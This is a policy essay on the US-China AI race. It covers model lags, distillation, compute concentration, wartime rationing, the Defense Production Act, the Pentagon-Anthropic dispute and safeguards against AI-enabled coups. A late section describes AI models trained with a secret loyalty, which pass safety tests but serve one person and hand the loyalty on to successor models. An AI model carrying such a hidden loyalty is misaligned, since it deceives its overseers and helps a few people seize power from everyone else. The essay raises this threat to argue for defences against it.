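Researchers have measured the lag between leading and following models by comparing Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers inside it, so anyone can download and run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
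| Open behind closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open behind closed models, cyber tasks (AI Security Institute) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open behind closed models, cyber tasks (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Every model that has led Epoch AI's general index since 2023 is American, which supports the claim that compute gives a country better models. But the lead has mostly been a matter of months.

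For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and some long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

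AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the much larger jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Open models hadn't matched it by the summer. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A joint British and American test of a newer Chinese model had a similar result, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

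Public benchmarks may also understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers that may degrade the models' performance.

Users notice only a modest difference between the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, in March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449 on a leaderboard where people vote between two answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap implies people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

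### Why a large gap in compute gives a lag of months

Chinese developers have much less compute than a lag of a few months suggests. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. xAI trained Grok 4 with 86 times as much compute as Kimi, and it scored 147. The compute figures for the two American models are speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute between them and Kimi.

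Better algorithms explain part of this. If a follower learns of every improvement at once, it can match the leader's current model as soon as efficiency has improved enough to make up for its smaller number of chips:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly gain in efficiency).

Training has become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that refinements after the main training run add another threefold gain a year. With both gains, catching up would take about 13 months, which is still more than twice as long as Kimi took.

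Companies also differ in how well they use their compute, as Grok's score suggests. And a leader has to spend compute on failed experiments, which a follower can avoid by going straight to the method that worked.

The lag also changes with the stage of development. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one company jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and caught up. So even if the lag averages four months, the lead can be much larger early in an era. If automated research starts another era, the leader's first jump could be larger than any before, and developers could make far more progress in four months than they do now.

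### How a lead leaks away

A lead cannot grow longer than the time the leader's advances take to reach a rival with the chips to use them. If those advances leak within six months, the leader will be about six months ahead, however fast it moves. A lead of 12 to 24 months therefore depends on secrecy as well as compute.

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to learn a leading developer's methods. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a graph showing that o1 did better when it was given more computing time. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January and published its weights, so other developers could build on it.

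In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the follower worked examples that the leader's model can produce only because of long and expensive training. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to spot.

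Anthropic concedes that distillation also takes compute, so it only partly makes up for a shortage of chips. A developer that relies on distillation also tends to stay behind the model it copies. This may be why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones for three years without overtaking them.

Theft is rarer but could close a gap almost immediately. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without the compute that produced it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and many more to have it do research.

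Automated research could make secrets easier to keep. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, one reader argues that leaks and spying will decline once AI systems replace human researchers, because no employee will know important secrets and no spy can join a company staffed by AI. He concludes that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked or embargoed it. The argument is persuasive about human spies but weaker about distillation, because a company that sells access to its best model also sells outputs that rivals can train on, and a company that stops selling access loses the revenue that pays for its chips.

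An autocratic state project could keep its secrets more easily because it needs no customers, publishes no papers, and has staff who can't leave for a foreign rival. If an autocracy did get ahead, its lead might therefore last longer than an American company's does now. At present, though, Chinese companies publish the weights of very good models, although Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep the best ones to themselves.

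### From better models to power

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the last step, from models to power. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper that he considers unfounded. Four of them matter most for the fifth premise.

The first is the short timeline. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and the company now writes about 2028. Ding replies that forecasters have said such AI is two years away for as long as he has worked in the field. His warning is fair for such forecasts in general but weaker against this paper, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier dates.

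Ding's strongest objection is that new technologies spread slowly. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those that affect most of the economy, and found that each took a long time to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. Organisations also have to change how they work to use a new technology. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the environment it worked in. Ding asks how long an army or a whole economy would take to make similar changes.

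Some figures suggest that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The Next Web (2026) reports, from Stanford's index, that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet. But the United States, which makes the best models, ranked only 24th in the world, at 28%, while the UAE reached 54%. Having the best models therefore doesn't guarantee the widest use. Asking a chatbot for help is also a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI, so these figures don't refute most of Ding's objection.

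Ding also doubts that China would beat the United States at adopting AI even if its models were as good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong suppliers such as Alibaba. In a forthcoming study, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.

There is some evidence against him. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that China leads in robots, so it can spread a technology through its factories. Chinese models are also popular with developers abroad. In July 2026 they held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios adds that most corporate work doesn't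 need the smartest model. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and Anthropic says large companies still mostly prefer closed models.

Lastly, Ding rejects the idea that the only options are American leadership and a world under authoritarian AI. He worries about surveillance too, but thinks it would take much more than China keeping pace in AI to entrench repression around the world. Many people once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and he thinks the fear that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship repeats their mistake in reverse. The industry also doesn't divide neatly into American and Chinese halves. For example, Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

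A reader commenting under the newsletter gives the best answer to Ding, which is that apart from one sentence, he discounts the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories, write manuals and retrain staff, none of which the technologies could do themselves. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the redesign itself, including the cleanup that OpenAI's engineers spent their Fridays on. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads through the office work in an economy or an army, but a better guide for equipment that somebody has to build and decisions that generals want to make themselves.

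Computer attack and defence need the least reorganisation. Using Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding partly accepts this argument, because Chinese rules may oblige companies to report vulnerabilities to the state. But the rules are ambiguous about who has to report what, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Even so, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in this field, and a country could use it long before AI had transformed the rest of its armed forces.

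### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

The most extreme version of the fifth premise needs no attack at all. Forethought asks whether the leading country in AI could simply grow until the others no longer mattered. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two grow at the same rate, one that is twice as large stays twice as large. But once AI and robots can do almost all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate could keep rising. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

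Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, k is a constant and t is time. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has three times as much when its own economy has doubled, and 51 times as much when its economy has grown fiftyfold.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a different illustration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Output follows the curve e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time further along it. The ratio between the two economies is then

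e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1).

It is 2.7 at the start, about 20 when t is 1, and about 150 when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, it would stay at 2.7.

The leader's advantage grows this much only if the follower stays a full unit of time behind. If the unit is a year and leakage holds the lag at four months, the current figure for open models, the leader's economy is 2.2 times as large as the follower's after one year and 4.2 times after two. That is still a big advantage, but far smaller than 150 times.

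Both illustrations assume that growth keeps accelerating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) observes that growth in world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, because labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. But income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth and finds it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but concludes that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The open questions include regulation and physical bottlenecks. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect any great acceleration.

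Even with accelerating growth, the leader can outgrow the rest of the world combined only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

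The leader must also be willing to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in Forethought's example a sudden break in trade cuts everyone's output by two-thirds for a time. A government might accept that loss if output later doubles every year or faster.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that others would copy the leader's technology. The leader would have to stop that technology from spreading, against the interests of its own companies. If American AI companies compete for customers, they will sell advice to German factories, which will use it to build robots in Germany. Preventing this would take a government with tight control over its companies, or a small group that had seized power. Forethought thinks the most likely case is an alliance that excludes its authoritarian rivals.

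A leader that met all these conditions might still lose its advantage when it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. It could prevent that by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead could stay ahead permanently. However, it isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

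An autocracy could meet some of these conditions more easily than a democracy, such as blocking exports and forcing its companies to cooperate. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so any China-led group would start below half unless its share first rose or some American allies changed sides.

China's best chance of gaining power may be industry rather than compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once robots can build factories, authoritarian countries might expand their industrial base faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. China would need AI that can design and run those factories, but it wouldn't need to be the first to develop it. If advances keep leaking within months, a country with abundant electricity and many factories could gain more from AI than the country that develops the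 best model.

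## Whether a democracy could concentrate compute and keep its safeguards

The sixth premise is that democracies can match an autocracy's compute only by giving up their safeguards. The three kinds of safeguards are consent and legal review, safety testing, and the division of power. They protect different people and slow a country down by different amounts, so a democracy that relaxes one can still keep the others.

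### What the safeguards protect and what they cost

Consent and legal review protect people who live near a data centre or share a power grid with it. For example, when a developer wants to run gas turbines beside a residential area, the review of its air permit protects the people who would breathe the exhaust. These safeguards slow construction, but some delays protect nobody, such as when a developer that already has land, money and chips waits years in a grid queue behind speculative projects that nobody will build. A grid operator could shorten the queue by demanding large deposits, without taking away any resident's rights.

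Reforms often cut both unnecessary waiting and delays that protect people. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would give federal agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. Those deadlines mostly remove waiting. The bill would also reduce protection by giving opponents only 150 days to sue and limiting who may bring certain challenges. But data centres would have to pay for the transmission lines they need, so other customers would be better protected than they are now.

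Safety testing protects users and the public from models that could do serious harm. How far it sets a project back in a race depends on the size of the project's lead. In the simple model of automated research used earlier, a project with five times its rival's compute could stop work for 6.6 months of every year, and its rival would only match its progress. With equal compute, a week of testing sets the project back a week, unless it can develop its next model while testing the current one.

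Dividing power among several AI developers protects everyone from whoever controls the most capable AI, but it also means that no company or agency can have most of a country's chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now and bring its training runs forward by about a year. The division of power is the safeguard that such pooling would threaten. A democracy can keep several independent developers while clearing its queues for grid connections, but not while putting most of its chips into one project.

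### How the United States rationed metal

Democracies have concentrated scarce inputs before. In 1942 American factories needed more metal than the mills could supply, and the government at first responded by giving orders priority ratings. Mills filled the highest-rated orders first, but there was no limit on how many orders could get the top rating, so officials gave it to more orders than the mills had metal to fill.

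In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, but nearly every weapon needed at least one of them, so the Board could steer most war production. The plan came fully into force in July 1943.

1. Each contractor drew up a bill of materials, which listed how much of each metal a tank or ship took and when the factory would need it.
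2. The contractor sent this to the agency that had placed the order, such as the Navy or the War Department. The agency added up its needs for each quarter. One agency made claims on behalf of civilians.
3. The Board estimated how much metal the mills would produce in that quarter, compared it with the claims, and allotted each agency a fixed tonnage.
4. Each agency cut its programmes until they fitted its allotment. It then divided the metal among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors.
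5. A contractor quoted its allotment number when it ordered from a mill, and the mill gave such orders precedence over any without a number.

The Board decided how much metal each agency got, and an agency couldn't use more than its allotment. But the agencies chose what to build with the metal, and private companies kept their factories and engineers.

In March 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman, a senator from the president's party, to investigate defence contracts. It could summon witnesses and documents, and it held more than 400 public hearings over seven years. The committee found that a steel mill had faked quality tests on plate for ships and that an aircraft company had delivered defective engines. Its early criticism of muddled procurement also helped to persuade President Roosevelt to create the War Production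 Board. This oversight probably sped up the war effort, because defective engines and wasted steel cause delays too.

But the committee did not examine the programme that most resembled a secret AI project. In June 1943 its investigators asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. The plant's purpose was to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Truman got a full account of the bomb only after he became president in 1945.

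The powers ended soon after the war. In March 1942, Congress granted the power to allocate materials only until the end of 1944, and the two houses could vote to end it sooner. They renewed it several times, but the Board dropped the metals plan within weeks of Japan's surrender and closed that November. Americans also voted in national elections in 1942 and 1944, at the height of the mobilisation.

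Other safeguards did fail. The government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order that had removed them from their homes. Internment was a grave abuse, and it did not increase steel production. A democracy under threat may give up safeguards that have nothing to do with the resources it needs.

### How much the main powers mobilised

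In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison compares countries' military spending as a share of national income, including in 1943.

| Country | Military share of national income, 1943 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 70% |
| Soviet Union | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 55% |
| Japan | 43% |
| United States | 42% |
| Italy | 21% |

The two countries that mobilised most were dictatorships, and so was the one that mobilised least. Britain mobilised more than Japan or Italy, and in 1940 its share was slightly higher than Germany's. Distance from the enemy probably mattered as much as the form of government, since the United States had no front line at home and the Soviet Union was fighting for survival on its own territory.

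The American economy was more than three times as large as Germany's, so the United States spent about twice as much on the war while mobilising a much smaller share of its output. Similarly, a country with a large national stock of compute doesn't need to concentrate a high share of it to match a country with a smaller stock.

### Where chips differ from steel

The Board could give orders to the American mills that made most of the steel it allotted, but Washington has no such authority over the Taiwanese factories that make many of the best American-designed chips.

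Planners also knew how much steel a tank took. Nobody can list in advance what a research breakthrough will require, so officials who allot compute would have to guess which project could use it best. The metals plan didn't require such guesses, because it divided metal among many producers of weapons the armed forces had already chosen.

Compute is easier to reallocate after an emergency than steel was, because a data centre can switch to another customer within hours, while steel in a sunken ship is gone. Giving up the power that came with the allocation is harder. The Board's power over the economy disappeared once the war was over and it let the mills sell to carmakers again, but a national AI project that returned every chip it had borrowed would still have the model it had trained on them. There may also be no obvious time to stop, since an AI race has no clear end comparable to Japan's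 surrender.

### What American law allows now

The closest modern counterpart to the Board's authority is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains the act's two main powers. One of them, the priority power, lets the president put a government order ahead of all others. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and could presumably use it to put a national AI project first in line for Nvidia's chips.

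The allocation power goes further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. A related clause lets him make companies accept contracts. Taken literally, this lets him order a cloud company to give its data centres to one project. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and it redirected medical supplies in the pandemic. But presidents have barely used the power since the 1950s, so its limits are unclear. Courts have also become sceptical of governments that claim vast powers under vaguely worded laws.

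Rozenshtein argues that a government order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from a product the company already sells. If he is right, the government would have a fairly strong case for redirecting compute, because cloud companies already rent it out. Forcing a developer to build a different kind of model would be much harder to justify.

Other parts of the Act let the government lend money to producers and demand information. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to order developers to report their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order at the start of his second term.

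### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the 24th. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Anthropic had until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, or officials might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act to use its software anyway.

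The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The best argument for the Pentagon's position, given in Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, is that Congress, the courts and the chain of command hold the military to account in a democracy, and a supplier's contract cannot replace them.

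In its discussions with the Department of War, Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. He argued that the law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant and use AI to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also called two threats made during the dispute contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

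The government carried out only the first threat. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that its contract required (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

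No court has ruled on whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government if officials want the same model without the contractual limits, but that the government would have a weaker legal case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. He adds that a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports a warning from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that using the Act this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

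The dispute over terms of use is also relevant to concentrating compute. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court because it was a private company. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because other developers had reportedly accepted those terms. If all American frontier development had taken place in one government project, no outside developer could have refused, and the military would have had no other supplier.

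### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho define a national project as one that the government starts, that pools private compute, and that costs as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's share would now be about $244 billion a year. In July 2025 they estimated that such a project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It could then train a model with roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, and would reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

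Private spending has since outpaced part of this estimate. Four American companies plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, three times Apollo's share. The United States had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and if it gets three-quarters of what Nvidia makes in 2026, it will pass 27 million one year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed. A national project would therefore add little money and would mainly bring existing chips under one management.

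Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They calculate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, about 30% more than New York City uses on average, and think new gas plants could supply it. But they assume that chips doing 40% of their theoretical maximum work draw only 40% of their power. At full power, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity they count on for 2027. The project could still spread its work over several sites. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that developers need time for test runs before they can train a model so much larger than the last one.

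The United States wouldn't need a project of this size to match China. If China pooled all its compute, which is 14% of the world's total, an American project could match it with 19% of the American stock. OpenAI already uses about 12%, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind together use about 22%. The United States could in principle have five projects, each with as much compute as all of China, although much of that compute now serves users. On present figures, premise 6 is false about compute, because the United States can match a fully concentrated China and still have several independent projects.

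### One Western project or several

Some people want a single project for other reasons. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs the case for merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The main argument for merging AI projects into one is that it would remove most of the pressure on companies to neglect safety in order to release their models before competitors. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could also reduce this pressure, and that competition has benefits, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and customers may prefer the safer product.

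The number of projects also affects the risk. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building something catastrophic, five projects would together carry a 23% risk. Real projects' risks aren't independent, since projects use similar methods and learn from one another's accidents. A single project might also be more dangerous than any of the five, because no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes.

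Merging American AI developers could lengthen the country's lead over China by pooling compute, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But bureaucracy might slow the merged project, and China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the American model. Secrets would be easier to protect with fewer sites to guard and more government help, but they would also be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell how these effects balance out.

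They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. They list several ways they could be wrong, including that China may not have enough compute to respond. China's chip shortage makes that quite plausible, so a merger might lengthen the American lead more than they expected. But the shortage also makes a merger less necessary, since separate American projects can already match the compute China could pool.

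Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one central project and several separate ones matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. A central project could be limited to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Separate projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Their main worry about a central project is that it might ignore its limits once it became powerful enough.

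### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Nobody has yet been able to seize or keep a country alone, because they need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove this check in three ways.

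The head of a state or company could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. If such systems ran the security forces and ministries, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when an opportunity arose. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The army and the government might adopt these systems without knowing about the loyalty.

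A small group could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems for a time. It could use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons while nobody else had AI good enough to resist. Automated research makes this more likely, because the chips that run a project's automated researchers could run thousands of AI strategists and hackers instead.

All three are easier if a country has only one frontier project. Fewer outsiders could detect a secret loyalty, and no other developer would have comparable systems. Autocrats have a similar reason to fear a project that controls most of their country's chips, but in a democracy the head of government might be the one who uses such a project.

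The argument is still theoretical, because an army of loyal machines would need AI far more reliable than today's models, which Amodei considers unfit to run autonomous weapons. Exclusive access is the more immediate danger, since it doesn't require replacing soldiers with machines.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power, and build the prohibition into the systems so that it applies even to the people in charge. Outside experts would test models for secret loyalties, developers would publish what their systems can do, and several bodies would have access to the most capable systems. Armed forces would buy AI systems from more than one developer.

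The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it would be to put safeguards into practice. A military AI that refuses illegal orders helps protect against a coup, but the Pentagon feared a model whose developer had decided what it would refuse. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI. That would answer part of the Pentagon's objection, because elected legislators, rather than a company, would decide which orders a system had to refuse.

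### Democracies also build tools for repression

A democracy's AI systems may not be safe in the hands of whoever wins office. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) followed six AI systems through ten stages, from the first idea to present use. The systems include licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a Chinese policing platform and a Russian surveillance system. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the type of regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. These features include the use of administrative data for policing, gaps in regulation, and users who ignore the rules for human oversight.

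Six cases are too few to show that such features are equally common or equally harmful in democracies and autocracies. The researchers also chose surveillance, policing and information-control systems, where such features are likely. But the result undermines the idea that elections alone prevent misuse.

Dividing a system among many organisations doesn't guarantee protection either. Sania and colleagues found that systems run by the security services often escaped formal oversight, while in those split among many organisations, each participant could leave responsibility to the others. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that governments almost never deploy AI with technical safeguards switched on by default.

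### How to make emergency concentration reversible

A democracy might still want to pool its compute in an emergency, for instance if China were suddenly far ahead. Whether it could undo this later would depend mainly on five conditions.

The first is a time limit that is hard to renew without debate. The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since 1950, but Congress has kept renewing it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a limited wartime tool has become a general instrument of presidential economic policy. In October 2026 the government was using the Act to fund a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Act was due to expire on 30 September, but a draft stopgap spending bill by the Senate Appropriations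 Committee (2026) extended it in the same list as grain inspection and food aid. A legislator can hardly vote against that list without also voting to shut down the government.

A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would let the president control the civilian distribution of a material for at most one year, plus 180 days if he personally reports to Congress that the extension is essential. That would be a strict limit for steel, but a limit of a few months would suit compute better, because the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling about every 131 days. At that rate, task length would grow eighteenfold in the year and a half the bill allows.

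Legislators should also have to consent before the government pools any compute, and they need to be able to see how it uses the chips afterwards. A committee like Truman's would have to include members cleared to inspect secret work, so that it could examine the most important project. Congress isn't ready for this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November promising close scrutiny of AI companies. But some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

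Several operators should run the data centres. If chip owners lend computing capacity but keep physical control of the chips, they can take the capacity back when the law expires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chipmaking across democratic countries. This would also let allies withhold support from an American government that refused to give up its powers.

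A project that returned its chips would still have the model it had trained on them, so other developers need some access to what the project builds. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making a leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more chips. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At those rates, the buyers would be roughly eleven months behind. That would limit the project's advantage, though eleven months might still be too long if automated research had greatly accelerated progress.

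Finally, outside auditors should check the project and report to the legislature as well as the president. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In a national project, the auditors would also have to look for secret loyalties and examine records of who had used the strongest systems and for what purpose. It would be simpler to confirm that the project had given the compute back, which they could do by counting the chips and measuring the electricity used at each site.

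## Staying ahead without central control

On present figures, an American project with 19% of US compute could match all of China's. That percentage is China's compute divided by America's, so it rises as China catches up. If China had half as much compute as the United States, an American project would need half of US compute to match a fully pooled Chinese effort, and the United States could support only two such projects. A democracy that wants to leave its compute spread among many owners therefore has to keep several times as much as its rival. It can build faster at home, combine resources with its allies, or deny chips to the rival.

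### Building faster

Building faster counters the third premise, that autocracies add compute faster. It also bears on the sixth, because a country can remove pointless delays without giving up any safeguard. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that how soon a site gets power matters more to a developer than cheap electricity or tax breaks, so they advise democracies to shorten the wait rather than subsidise data centres. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a single 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier is worth, but Indian taxpayers bear the cost. A government that can get sites powered quickly doesn't have to pay developers, and can ask them for something in return.

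The main proposal is for a government to publish criteria and give projects that meet them a quicker review and a place at the front of the queue for a grid connection. The criteria might include using clean energy, paying for new power plants and grid upgrades, making tax commitments, or agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. The British government hopes that its AI Growth Zones, which work roughly like this, will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. France has found twelve sites where land permitting is already complete, and four more near power stations that could connect almost immediately.

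Queue reform would help every serious project, even those that don't qualify for a fast lane. Fees would deter the speculative requests that clog the queue. Industry insiders told the Carnegie researchers that two-thirds of data centre requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. Operators could also assess requests in batches or let companies trade places in the queue.

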